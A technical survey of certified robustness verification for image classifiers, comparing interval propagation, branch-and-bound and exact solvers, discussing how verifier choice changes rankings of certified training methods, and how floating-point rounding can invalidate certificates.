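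β-CROWN fixes this by adding a term with an adjustable weight β ≥ 0. In the case x ≥ 0, the program subtracts βx from the expression for y. Since βx cannot be negative there, this can only lower the expression, so its minimum is still a valid bound. With β = ½, the expression becomes 0.25 everywhere, which proves the property. In the case x < 0, the program adds βx instead and again gets 0.25. The program uses gradient steps to search for good values of β and the slopes of the lower lines together. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound.

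In this small example, a verifier could shrink the box to one side of x = 0. That does not work for neurons in deeper layers, because the inputs that turn such a neuron on do not generally form a box.

The extra terms also let the verifier detect contradictory cases. Suppose one neuron has the input x and another has x + 0.5. The first cannot be active while the second is inactive, because no x satisfies both x ≥ 0 and x + 0.5 < 0. If the terms for these two splits use the same β, they are −βx and β(x + 0.5), which add up to 0.5β. The bound therefore grows without limit as β increases, and the verifier can discard the case. Without these terms, a verifier needs a linear-programming solver to detect such contradictions.

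*Beta-CROWN* compares the approaches on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit per property. An older branch-and-bound verifier that solves linear programs left 36%, 49% and 39% of the properties undecided. β-CROWN, with its better rule for choosing neurons, left 3%, 2% and 0% undecided.

### The exact check of interval-trained networks

Gowal and colleagues used an exact solver so that their comparison would not favour networks trained on interval bounds. They ran Tjeng and colleagues' encoding in Gurobi, a commercial solver, for up to ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they solved a linear relaxation of the problem, and if that failed too, they counted the image as an error. Their figures can therefore overstate the true error but not understate it, apart from numerical mistakes in the solver. They tested all 10,000 test images from each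 of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 26,000 images from SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers.

The table gives error rates for the interval-trained networks. An open case is an image that interval propagation does not certify and the PGD attack does not break.

| Images and radius | Verified error, intervals | Verified error, exact solver | Error under PGD attack | Share of open cases that the solver certified |
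|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 2.11% | 85% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 3.90% | 8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 6.12% | 8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 10.34% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 45.09% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 65.23% | 15% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 32.46% | 25% |

Interval propagation certifies about 88% as many images as the solver on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and at least 97% as many in every other row. An interval score is therefore a good estimate of the exact score for most of these networks. By contrast, CROWN and DeepZ failed to confirm most interval certificates in the cross-tests on MNIST at radius 0.3.

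The gap between intervals and the solver does not grow steadily with the test radius, possibly because the training radius also varies. For the MNIST test at 0.1, Gowal and colleagues used a network trained at 0.2. For the other three radii, they used a network trained at 0.4, apparently the same one each time, since its error on unchanged images is always 1.66%. Training at a larger radius makes interval bounds tighter, as the measurements of propagation tightness showed. The same effect could explain why the solver adds so much more on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 than at 8/255.

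Many cases remain open after the exact check, including about 4.5% of the test images on MNIST at radius 0.4. The solver may have found counterexamples that PGD missed for some of these images and run out of time on others, but the error rates do not distinguish between the two.

Results from Tjeng and colleagues suggest that missed counterexamples are common at large radii. They tested a small convolutional MNIST network trained at radius 0.4 with bounds equivalent to DeepZ. PGD found counterexamples for 39.22% of the images, including those the network already misclassified. The exact solver gave a definite answer for every image and found counterexamples for 48.98%, so PGD had missed almost one image in ten. Gowal and colleagues used a different attack, so this miss rate may not apply to their results.

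The same network also shows that a solver can add many certificates even when training has optimised the verifier's own bounds. Its verified error was 62.49% with the DeepZ-type bounds, more than 13 percentage points above the exact value. The network of the same design at radius 0.1 was easier to verify, with a verified error of 5.82% using those bounds and an exact value of 4.38%.

The gains are larger still on networks trained only on attacks. *Beta-CROWN* tests one such MNIST network at radius 0.3 on 200 images. CROWN certified 1% of them and β-CROWN with branch and bound certified 70.5%, while PGD failed to find adversarial examples for 76.5%.

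The published totals for interval-trained networks do not show whether the solver confirmed each interval certificate. If it did, as it should, the difference between the solver and interval totals is the number of certificates the solver added. The two checks may also share code or methods, since a mixed-integer solver often takes its neuron bounds from interval arithmetic. An error in those bounds could lead both checks to the same wrong verdict.

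### Why interval training makes exact verification easier

The time an exact solver needs depends much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues measured both on MNIST at radius 0.1:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs per image | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, DeepZ bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
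| Larger convolutional, DeepZ bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Fully connected, PGD attacks | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long to verify as the one with 48,064. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one trained on attacks had more than four times as many unstable neurons and took almost 40 times as long. The solver could also rule out fewer rival classes in advance for that network, so it had more left to check.

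None of these networks was interval-trained, but interval training should have a similar effect. Lyu and colleagues found that it leaves many neurons dead, and the solver doesn't have to split on dead neurons. Interval training also makes the interval bounds tight, so the solver can identify stable neurons in its fastest preparatory step.

The comparison by Gowal and colleagues supports this explanation. They ran the solver on networks trained on PGD attacks, with the same architectures and time limits, and it could not establish a verified error below 100% for any of them. De Palma wrote in 2026 that verifiers still fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite better relaxations and faster hardware.

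De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that networks trained with interval bounds can be verified with those same bounds, without an exact solver. They add that the availability of branch and bound encouraged researchers to train with a mixture of attacks and interval bounds. Networks trained this way rely more on that stronger verifier, because training no longer forces their interval bounds to be tight.

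Network size still limits the use of exact solvers. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on reduced-size images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. An exact solver was too slow for this network, so they certified it with intervals alone. At radius 1/255, the verified error was 93.87% and the error under attack was 90.88%. About 3% of the images were therefore neither certified nor successfully attacked, and this test does not show how many of them an exact solver could have certified.

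### What a time limit changes

Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. However, raising the limit can still produce more verdicts, whereas a single CROWN pass gives the same bound regardless of the time allowed.

Under a time limit, a complete verifier can fail to certify images that an incomplete one certifies. Tjeng and colleagues gave their complete solver 20 minutes per image on the fully connected network trained with semidefinite bounds. It reduced the verified error from 34.77% to 30.81%, but timed out on 372 images that the older, incomplete verifier had certified.

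These figures imply that neither set of certificates contains the other. If both error rates refer to the same 10,000 images, the exact solver certified 6,919 and the incomplete verifier 6,523. The solver did not certify 372 of the incomplete verifier's images, so it must have certified 768 that the incomplete verifier did not. Accepting a proof from either program would certify 7,291 images and lower the verified error to 27.09%.

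A branch-and-bound verifier could fail to confirm an interval certificate in the same way. On interval-trained networks, its initial linear bounds can be looser than interval bounds. It then has to split neurons or find better slopes to recover what interval propagation proves in one pass, and it may run out of time if many neurons are unstable. Running interval propagation first avoids this problem, as it does for linear relaxations.

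Complete verifiers can leave few images undecided. For a small MNIST network trained with DeepZ-type bounds, Gowal and colleagues counted 3 timeouts among 10,000 images at radius 0.1, 18 at 0.2 and 58 at 0.3. Even at 0.3, the timeouts could raise the verified error by at most 0.58 percentage points. Gowal and colleagues don't give timeout counts for the interval-trained networks.

The result also depends on how the program searches. *Beta-CROWN* compares branch-and-bound programs, including some that use the same bounding method but different rules for choosing the next neuron to split. On the hardest of the three CIFAR-10 networks, a better rule lowered the average time from 226 to 118 seconds and the share of timeouts from 6% to 3%. A published figure for "exact" certified accuracy therefore needs to include the time limit, hardware and search settings, unless the solver decided every image.

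### The missing evidence from SMT solvers

Most evidence on interval-trained networks comes from mixed-integer solvers and branch and bound. No published study seems to compare interval certificates for large interval-trained image classifiers with the results of an SMT solver.

The original Reluplex experiments were much smaller. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each. For a property about distant, slow aircraft, Reluplex found a proof for 41 networks and timed out on four. The successful proofs took about 110 hours in total and more than 1.5 million splits. These networks were not trained with certified training methods, and most of the properties covered regions much larger than the box around a single image.

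Tjeng and colleagues later found that their mixed-integer program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on small MNIST networks, based on published Reluplex times. Reluplex is therefore an unlikely choice for Gowal and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network, which has 230,000 hidden neurons.

Marabou is a more plausible candidate. Wu and colleagues tested version 2.0 on 745 problems from four applications, including robot navigation and explanations of a classifier's decisions. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of the problems and at least ten times as fast on 263. Wu and colleagues do not describe any of the networks as interval-trained, so the speed-up does not directly show how Marabou would handle such networks.

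Marabou might work well on an interval-trained network. If most of the network's neurons are stable, Marabou's first pass would replace them with linear equations and leave few for the search. Marabou can also compute bounds on the neurons, encode the remaining problem as a mixed-integer program and pass it to Gurobi, but this would largely repeat the test by Gowal and colleagues. Running Marabou's default search on the same images would be a more independent check.

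## How does the choice of verifier change comparisons of training methods?

The choice of verifier can reverse a comparison of training methods. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, interval propagation and a branch-and-bound verifier rank the same six networks in exactly opposite orders. The orders differ because the best recent training methods are no longer designed to make interval bounds tight, so they depend on a precise verifier after training. They still use intervals during training because tighter relaxations have generally produced worse networks.

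### The paradox of certified training

Training with a verifier that proves more usually gives worse results, which researchers call the paradox of certified training. Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with each of five relaxations and certified each network with the same relaxation. The test radius was 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

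| Relaxation | Continuous | Sensitivity | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, conv. | Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Fashion-MNIST, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | low | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | no | low | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN | no | high | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |
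| DeepZ | yes | high | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | no | high | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |

Training on interval bounds comes first in five of the six columns, even though interval propagation certifies the fewest images on ordinarily trained networks. The CROWN-IBP row refers to training on CROWN-IBP bounds throughout. The method usually called CROWN-IBP gradually moves to interval bounds and can often outperform pure interval training.

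Each row changes the verifier as well as the training, so loose verification could explain part of the paradox. At small radii it may explain all of it. On MNIST at 0.1, the DeepZ-trained network in the train-by-certify grid did at least as well as the interval-trained one when a linear relaxation certified both. At large radii, a better verifier does not seem to remove the paradox. In the exact checks at 0.4, the verified error was about 49% for a network trained with DeepZ-type bounds and 15% for an interval-trained one, although the architectures differ.

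### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues explain the paradox with two properties of the training loss, continuity and sensitivity. A relaxation is continuous if a tiny change in the weights never makes its bounds jump. It is sensitive if its bounds are complicated, strongly curved functions of the weights. Gradient descent works poorly when the loss has jumps or strong curvature.

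Their example of a jump has a single weight w. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1 the neuron is unstable, and the true minimum of the output is always 1. The proved lower bounds are:

intervals: 1

CROWN: 1 for w below 0, and w for w above 0

DeepZ: (1 + w²)/2

As in the earlier example with a bias, CROWN's rule switches lower lines at zero, and its bound drops from 1 to 0. The bound is flat just below zero, so the gradient there does not steer training away from the drop.

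DeepZ's bound, derived from the formula for its lower line, has no jump, but it illustrates sensitivity. The line's slope is (1 + w)/2, and w also enters through the neuron's input, so the bound is a curve with its lowest point at w = 0. Gradient steps to raise the bound lead to w = 1 from positive values of w and to w = −1 from negative values, and the gradient vanishes at w = 0. Interval propagation is exact here for every w.

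In deeper networks these products pile up. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient and ask how the final bound depends on δ. For intervals and hBox, the dependence consists of straight pieces. For DeepZ and CROWN, it is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach

2 · 3^B · M^(B+1)

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is the number of hidden layers minus one. Four hidden layers of 100 neurons give a limit of 5.4 billion. This is only an upper limit, and the polynomials' coefficients matter too, so the number does not measure how hard a given network is to train. Plots for a five-layer MNIST network are more direct evidence. They show jumps for hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP, and none for intervals or DeepZ.

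The best evidence that jumps do harm comes from deliberately weakened versions of interval propagation. One version widens every interval by ω at both ends before each ReLU. The others widen each end by an amount between 0 and ω that repeatedly grows and then suddenly resets as the endpoint moves, so their bounds are tighter but jump. With ω = 2, the version without jumps reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST, averaged over four runs. A version with few jumps reached 78.3%. Certified accuracy fell to 68.0% with 100 times as many jumps, 24.9% with 300 times as many, and 11.3% with 1,000 times as many, which is about what a network scores by answering "one" to every digit. Tighter bounds therefore help when jumps are rare, but frequent jumps can cancel the benefit. The experiment does not show how much of CROWN's deficit comes from its own jumps.

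The relaxations were difficult to repair. For example, fixing the slope of CROWN's lower line at 1 for unstable neurons stops the switching but creates a new jump where a neuron becomes permanently inactive. None of the modifications that Jovanović and colleagues tried outperformed interval propagation.

### Training on less than the full interval bound

Interval training has a price of its own, since it forces the weights into a form that costs accuracy. Several newer methods therefore keep intervals but weaken their influence. Mao and colleagues describe the main ones:

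- SABR first runs an attack to find a damaging input, then propagates intervals only through a small box around it. In the CTBENCH settings for CIFAR-10, the small box has 0.1 times the training radius for the test at 2/255 and 0.7 times for the test at 8/255.
- TAPS cuts the network in two. Intervals give a box of possible values at the cut, and an attack searches this box for values that mislead the second part. The box is too large and the attack misses some bad cases, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.
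- MTL-IBP, the weighted average of attack loss and interval loss, gives the interval loss a weight of 0.01 in CTBENCH for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

The resulting losses can be smaller than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. This does not affect the soundness of the final certificates, because a separate verifier computes them after training. But with an interval weight of only 0.01, a network can keep much of the cancellation between neurons that interval bounds cannot capture.

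### Six networks under three verifiers

In an appendix to CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues isolate the effect of the verifier by certifying the same six CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255 with interval propagation, CROWN-IBP, and their full procedure. The full procedure runs MN-BaB for up to 1,000 seconds on each image that the two faster methods leave undecided.

| Training method | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified with MN-BaB | Correct under attack |
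|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

From top to bottom, the interval figures fall and the MN-BaB figures rise at every step. CROWN-IBP gives the same order as intervals, except that the first two networks are swapped. A researcher who used either fast verifier would conclude that MTL-IBP is the worst of the six methods.

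The attack results settle most of the ranking. From CROWN-IBP down to SABR, each network's certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy under attack of the network above it, so the first four networks are in the right order under MN-BaB and in reverse order under intervals. The order of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP remains open because the ranges between their certified and attack accuracies overlap.

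Using one verifier for every method does not make a comparison fair if that verifier favours one kind of training. Using different verifiers causes another error. If a paper certified MTL-IBP with branch and bound but IBP with interval bounds, MTL-IBP would lead by 64.41 − 54.22 = 10.19 percentage points on these networks. When MN-BaB certifies both, the lead is 8.42 points. The extra 1.77 points come from the verifier rather than the training.

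The same reversal appears in propagation tightness, which measures how closely interval bounds match the network's true range near an image. Across the networks that Mao and colleagues trained for small radii, certified accuracy always falls as tightness rises, and the best networks have a tightness close to zero. At large radii the pattern is much less clear, and networks of similar tightness can differ a lot in certified accuracy.

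Branch and bound can still handle the networks with loose intervals because few of their neurons are unstable. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Mao and colleagues saw 1.53% of neurons switch among random samples from the box, and interval bounds put the maximum at 3.42%. For the interval-trained network, the figures were 0.97% and 1.26%. The verifier therefore has more neurons to split for MTL-IBP, but not vastly more. Certifying the test set took about 75 hours for MTL-IBP and 36 hours for the interval-trained network.

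### Separating better tuning from better verification

CTBENCH was meant to remove both kinds of unfairness from published comparisons. Mao and colleagues put the methods into one code base, searched for good settings for each, and certified all the trained networks with the same procedure. They also corrected errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, which rescales neuron values using averages over a group of training images. In some programs, for example, these averages changed between the attack and the calculation of the ordinary loss, so the two parts of the loss were computed on slightly different networks.

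The advantage of the newer methods shrank at large radii. On MNIST at radius 0.3, earlier papers reported certified accuracy of 93.10% for interval training and 93.62% for the best newer method. After retraining, these rose to 93.80% and 93.95%. Mao and colleagues report that the relative reduction in certified error fell from 8.15% to 2.48%, but they divide by the better method's error. Dividing by the interval-trained network's error gives a fall from 7.5% to 2.4%. The remaining difference may be due to chance, since over three random seeds interval training averaged 93.82% and TAPS, the best method in the main results, averaged 93.90%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points for each.

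On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the newer methods kept a clear lead over interval training. Interval training rose from 52.85% in the literature to 55.99%, and MTL-IBP rose from 63.24% to 64.41%, so the gap between them narrowed from 10.4 to 8.4 points.

The 3.14-point rise for interval training combines the effects of better training and a possibly better verifier. The test with three verifiers limits how much of the rise the verifier can explain. Interval propagation alone certifies 54.22% on the retrained network, 1.37 points above the old figure. If the old figure also came from interval propagation, MN-BaB added the remaining 1.77 points. If it came from a stronger verifier, training explains more of the rise. Chance also contributed, since interval training averaged only 55.32% over three seeds.

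Other tests in the appendices separate the effect of the code from that of the settings. For interval training on MNIST at 0.3, CTBENCH with the old settings reached 93.18% certified accuracy, only 0.08 points above the published result, and tuning added another 0.62. The code mattered much more on a smaller, five-layer network. With the same settings in both programs, interval training reached 92.88% in CTBENCH and 81.81% in an earlier code base, while MTL-IBP reached 92.49% and 91.45%. Interval training therefore beat MTL-IBP by 0.39 points in CTBENCH but trailed it by 9.64 in the earlier code base. Mao and colleagues warn that the two effects cannot be fully separated, because their corrections allow settings that the old programs could not use.

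Tuning also requires choosing what to maximise. CTBENCH favours certified accuracy, and some of its gains came with lower accuracy on unchanged images. For CROWN-IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 53.97% to 57.11%, but accuracy on unchanged images fell from 71.52% to 67.60%.

The choice between branch-and-bound verifiers matters much less. Mao and colleagues compared two of them, MN-BaB and OVAL, on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, both certified 6,436 of the 10,000 images, neither certified 3,549, and they differed on the other 15. At 8/255, they differed on nine. On networks like these, switching verifiers would change certified accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points.

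### Networks and images that resist certification

The agreement between precise verifiers does not extend to networks trained only on attacks. CTBENCH reports about 0% for such networks on all three datasets, but each figure is based on only ten images, too few for a reliable estimate. De Palma ran OVAL on the first 500 test images for similar networks and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) at 1/255. If the true share were 17.4%, ten randomly chosen images would all fail certification about 15% of the time.

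The 17.4% figure may itself be too high. De Palma's certified training method scored 32.6% on the same 500 TinyImageNet images but averaged 27.61% in the full evaluation, so these images seem easier than most. Even so, "about 0%" is too low as a general description of what branch and bound can prove about such networks.

Networks from different certified training methods tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted, for each test image, how many of six networks they could certify, and compared the counts with what independent failures would produce:

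| Images and radius | Certified for none | Expected | Certified for all six | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

A shared weakness of the verifier could leave different networks without certificates for the same images, but on MNIST it can explain only a small part of this overlap. At radius 0.3, the TAPS network has no certificate for 6.05% of images, and attacks succeed on 5.34%, so in most of these cases the network is not robust. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder than others. The overlap also occurs between different architectures. With interval training, a five-layer and a seven-layer network both lacked certificates for 526 images, compared with the 48 expected if their failures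 were independent.

Because of this overlap, the comparisons depend on small numbers of images. On MNIST at 0.3, the six networks differ on only 368 of the 10,000 images, so a verifier that missed a few dozen provable cases for one network could change the ranking.

### Results from 2026

Work published in 2026 still mixes verifiers, although all of them now use branch and bound. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains a network on a mixture of attacks and intervals while also pulling its hidden values towards those of a "teacher" network trained on attacks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced AD-CERT, which combines the interval loss with a term that makes the network's answers on attacked images resemble the teacher's answers on unchanged ones. The results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 are:

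| Method | Source | Verifier | Correct on unchanged images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB, 1,000 s | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| MTL-IBP | De Palma, mean of 4 runs | OVAL, 600 s | 79.87% | 63.21% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma, mean of 6 runs | OVAL, 600 s | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CC-Dist | Melis and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | 81.04% | 59.80% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | 79.21% | 65.08% |

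The two MTL-IBP rows differ by 1.2 points. The verifiers probably account for little of this difference, because MN-BaB and OVAL agreed closely in the earlier test. Different training is a more likely cause, since the network with fewer certificates classifies more unchanged images correctly.

In their main comparison, Melis and colleagues set AD-CERT's 65.08%, measured with α,β-CROWN, beside MN-BaB figures from CTBENCH and a figure of 64.60% for CC-Dist from De Palma's work. AD-CERT leads MTL-IBP by 0.67 points and CC-Dist by 0.48. If α,β-CROWN agrees with the other two verifiers as well as they agree with each other, the choice of verifier cannot explain these leads. But MTL-IBP's results in CTBENCH had a standard deviation of 0.37 points across seeds, so a lead of this size in a single run is weak evidence that AD-CERT is better.

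Melis and colleagues also trained CC-Dist themselves and certified it in the same way as AD-CERT. The gap then grew from 0.48 to 5.40 points, with AD-CERT ahead at 65.20%. The comparison was still not fair in every respect, because CC-Dist ran with AD-CERT's settings and a different teacher from the original, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might help it. The result also does not show that AD-CERT networks are more robust, since the CC-Dist network withstood attacks on 69.97% of images and the AD-CERT network on 68.38%.

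In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue against comparing single networks. Each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so they searched for each method's best combinations of the two and compared the resulting curves. They certified the final networks with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Older methods did better than previously reported, and CROWN-IBP gained almost six points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 over the best earlier results. SABR and MTL-IBP still led at that radius. At 8/255, all four methods produced some of the best combinations, with IBP and CROWN-IBP ahead where ordinary accuracy was high.

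The verifier also affects which networks such a search selects for final certification. Running branch and bound on every candidate would take too long, so Kaulen and colleagues selected candidates by the accuracy that IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN could certify. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they also required at least 40% certified accuracy, apparently measured the same way. CROWN-IBP certifies 23.31% for the MTL-IBP network from CTBENCH, so that network would pass only if full CROWN certified many more of its images. The search may therefore have missed networks that only branch and bound can certify, which would understate what SABR and MTL-IBP can achieve.

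Once the candidates were fixed, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the final curves unchanged and reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should train networks that can be verified quickly instead of relying on ever longer time limits.

They also found that much of the literature, including CTBENCH, chooses settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings on a fifth of the training images instead, every method's curve on CIFAR-10 became worse. Having fewer images to train on could explain some of that loss, but published certified accuracies are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new images, whichever verifier produced them.

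## Does a certificate hold for the network as it runs?

A certificate holds for a running network only if the proof accounts for the computer's rounding errors, but most verifiers ignore these errors. They treat the network as a function of real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In tests on networks with ordinary weights, rounding has produced false certificates only in borderline cases, but someone who can alter the network can cause them for ordinary images too. Quantisation and pruning change the weights, so the original proof does not cover the altered network.

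### How rounding changes a result

The usual format, 32-bit floating point, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but just above that only every second one. The number 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2^24. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of addition:

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0

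(2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1

The exact sum is 1. If it were a margin, a verifier using real arithmetic would correctly prove it positive, but a machine that added the terms in the first order would compute 0, which is a tie.

A neuron may add thousands of products, and the mathematical definition of a network does not specify the order in which to add them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways the software library PyTorch computes a convolution and found that the outputs usually differed slightly after the first layer. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that common network file formats leave out such details, so a verifier cannot look up the right order in the file.

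Manino and colleagues also give the example of the activation function SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, so a correct proof over the real numbers that the function never decreases does not hold for the program.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output the deployed machine computes, whatever the order and precision of the operations.

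Outward rounding secures theoretical soundness. At every step, the verifier rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the exact result always stays inside the interval. But the machine's result may not. Suppose the machine computes (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic and gets 0. Interval analysis with outward rounding can give these results for the same sum:

| How the verifier computes | Interval | Contains the exact 1 | Contains the machine's 0 |
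|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, 32-bit | [0, 2] | yes | yes |
| Other order, 32-bit | [1, 1] | yes | no |
| Either order, 64-bit | [1, 1] | yes | no |

All three intervals are theoretically sound, but only the first covers what the deployed network computes. Extra precision in the verifier doesn't help, because it brings the verifier closer to the exact answer rather than to the answer the machine computes.

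Checking every order of addition is impractical for large sums, because there are three ways to add three numbers in pairs but more than 34 million ways to add ten. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness, which covers the network as it runs, takes far more computation than theoretical soundness, which assumes exact arithmetic. They tested several well-known verifiers on networks whose behaviour depended on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and all of the verifiers were vulnerable. Because these networks were designed to fool verifiers, the test does not show how often ordinary networks violate their certificates.

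Many leading tools do not guarantee even theoretical soundness. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN and Marabou are among the tools that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot) likewise describes a significant gap between the soundness of verification methods in theory and the soundness of the programs that implement them.

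### False certificates in tests

Jia and Rinard showed early on that rounding can make certificates false. They used MIPVerify, which implements the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, on two small convolutional networks trained on PGD attacks. The radius was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. From each dataset they took 32 images that the verifier had certified and darkened them until it could only just prove robustness. Such borderline images exist for any continuous network that is robust at some input but does not give every input the same label, because the worst-case margin changes continuously with the input and must take every small positive value before it reaches zero.

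When a network's top two class scores are nearly equal, rounding errors can decide the label. For each of the five convolution methods, Jia and Rinard searched the certified box for an image that PyTorch would classify differently. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Thirty-two of the successes used the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but has larger rounding errors.

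CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection in this test. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. An incomplete verifier usually stops proving robustness well before the true margin reaches zero, which leaves room for small errors. This protection is not reliable, however, because Jia and Rinard obtained false certificates from CROWN when they could choose the network as well as the input. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Banhelyi and colleagues, 2021) also showed that rounding errors can invalidate a complete verifier's guarantee, which assumes arbitrary-precision arithmetic.

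Murray asked whether the loose bounds in Lipschitz-based certification are enough to keep its certificates valid. This method computes a number L that limits how fast a margin can change, and certifies an image if every margin exceeds L·ε, where ε is the maximum Euclidean size of the change to the image (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The usual L is an overestimate that holds over the whole input space, which makes the check conservative. Murray tested a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof, so its own rounding could not cause any failure.

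On three ordinarily deployed 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. A search among images with normal 8-bit pixel values refuted no certificate at the networks' standard radii, which are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10.

The result changed when Murray added biases that enlarge rounding errors but leave the weights, and therefore L, unchanged. The search then refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion-MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). Each altered network lost less than two percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Since the search can miss counterexamples, the true numbers may be higher. Rounding therefore seems to pose little risk at common radii if the network comes from a trusted source, but a certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks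 from the originals.

### Margins, outward rounding and exact models

The easiest remedy is to leave some room for error, for example by verifying at a slightly larger radius or requiring the margin to exceed a small threshold. This takes almost no extra work, but Jia and Rinard point out that it guarantees nothing without a proof that the room is large enough. Rescaling a network's scores can also enlarge the rounding errors beyond any fixed threshold.

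Outward rounding can cover the deployed network if the verifier also performs the same operations as the network, in the same order and at the same precision. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than solving the problem in exact fractions, which would probably be too slow and would apply only to a network that also ran in exact arithmetic. But the proof would then depend on the implementation, and switching to the Winograd algorithm or a 16-bit format could invalidate it. They therefore recommend that verifiers state which implementations their proofs cover.

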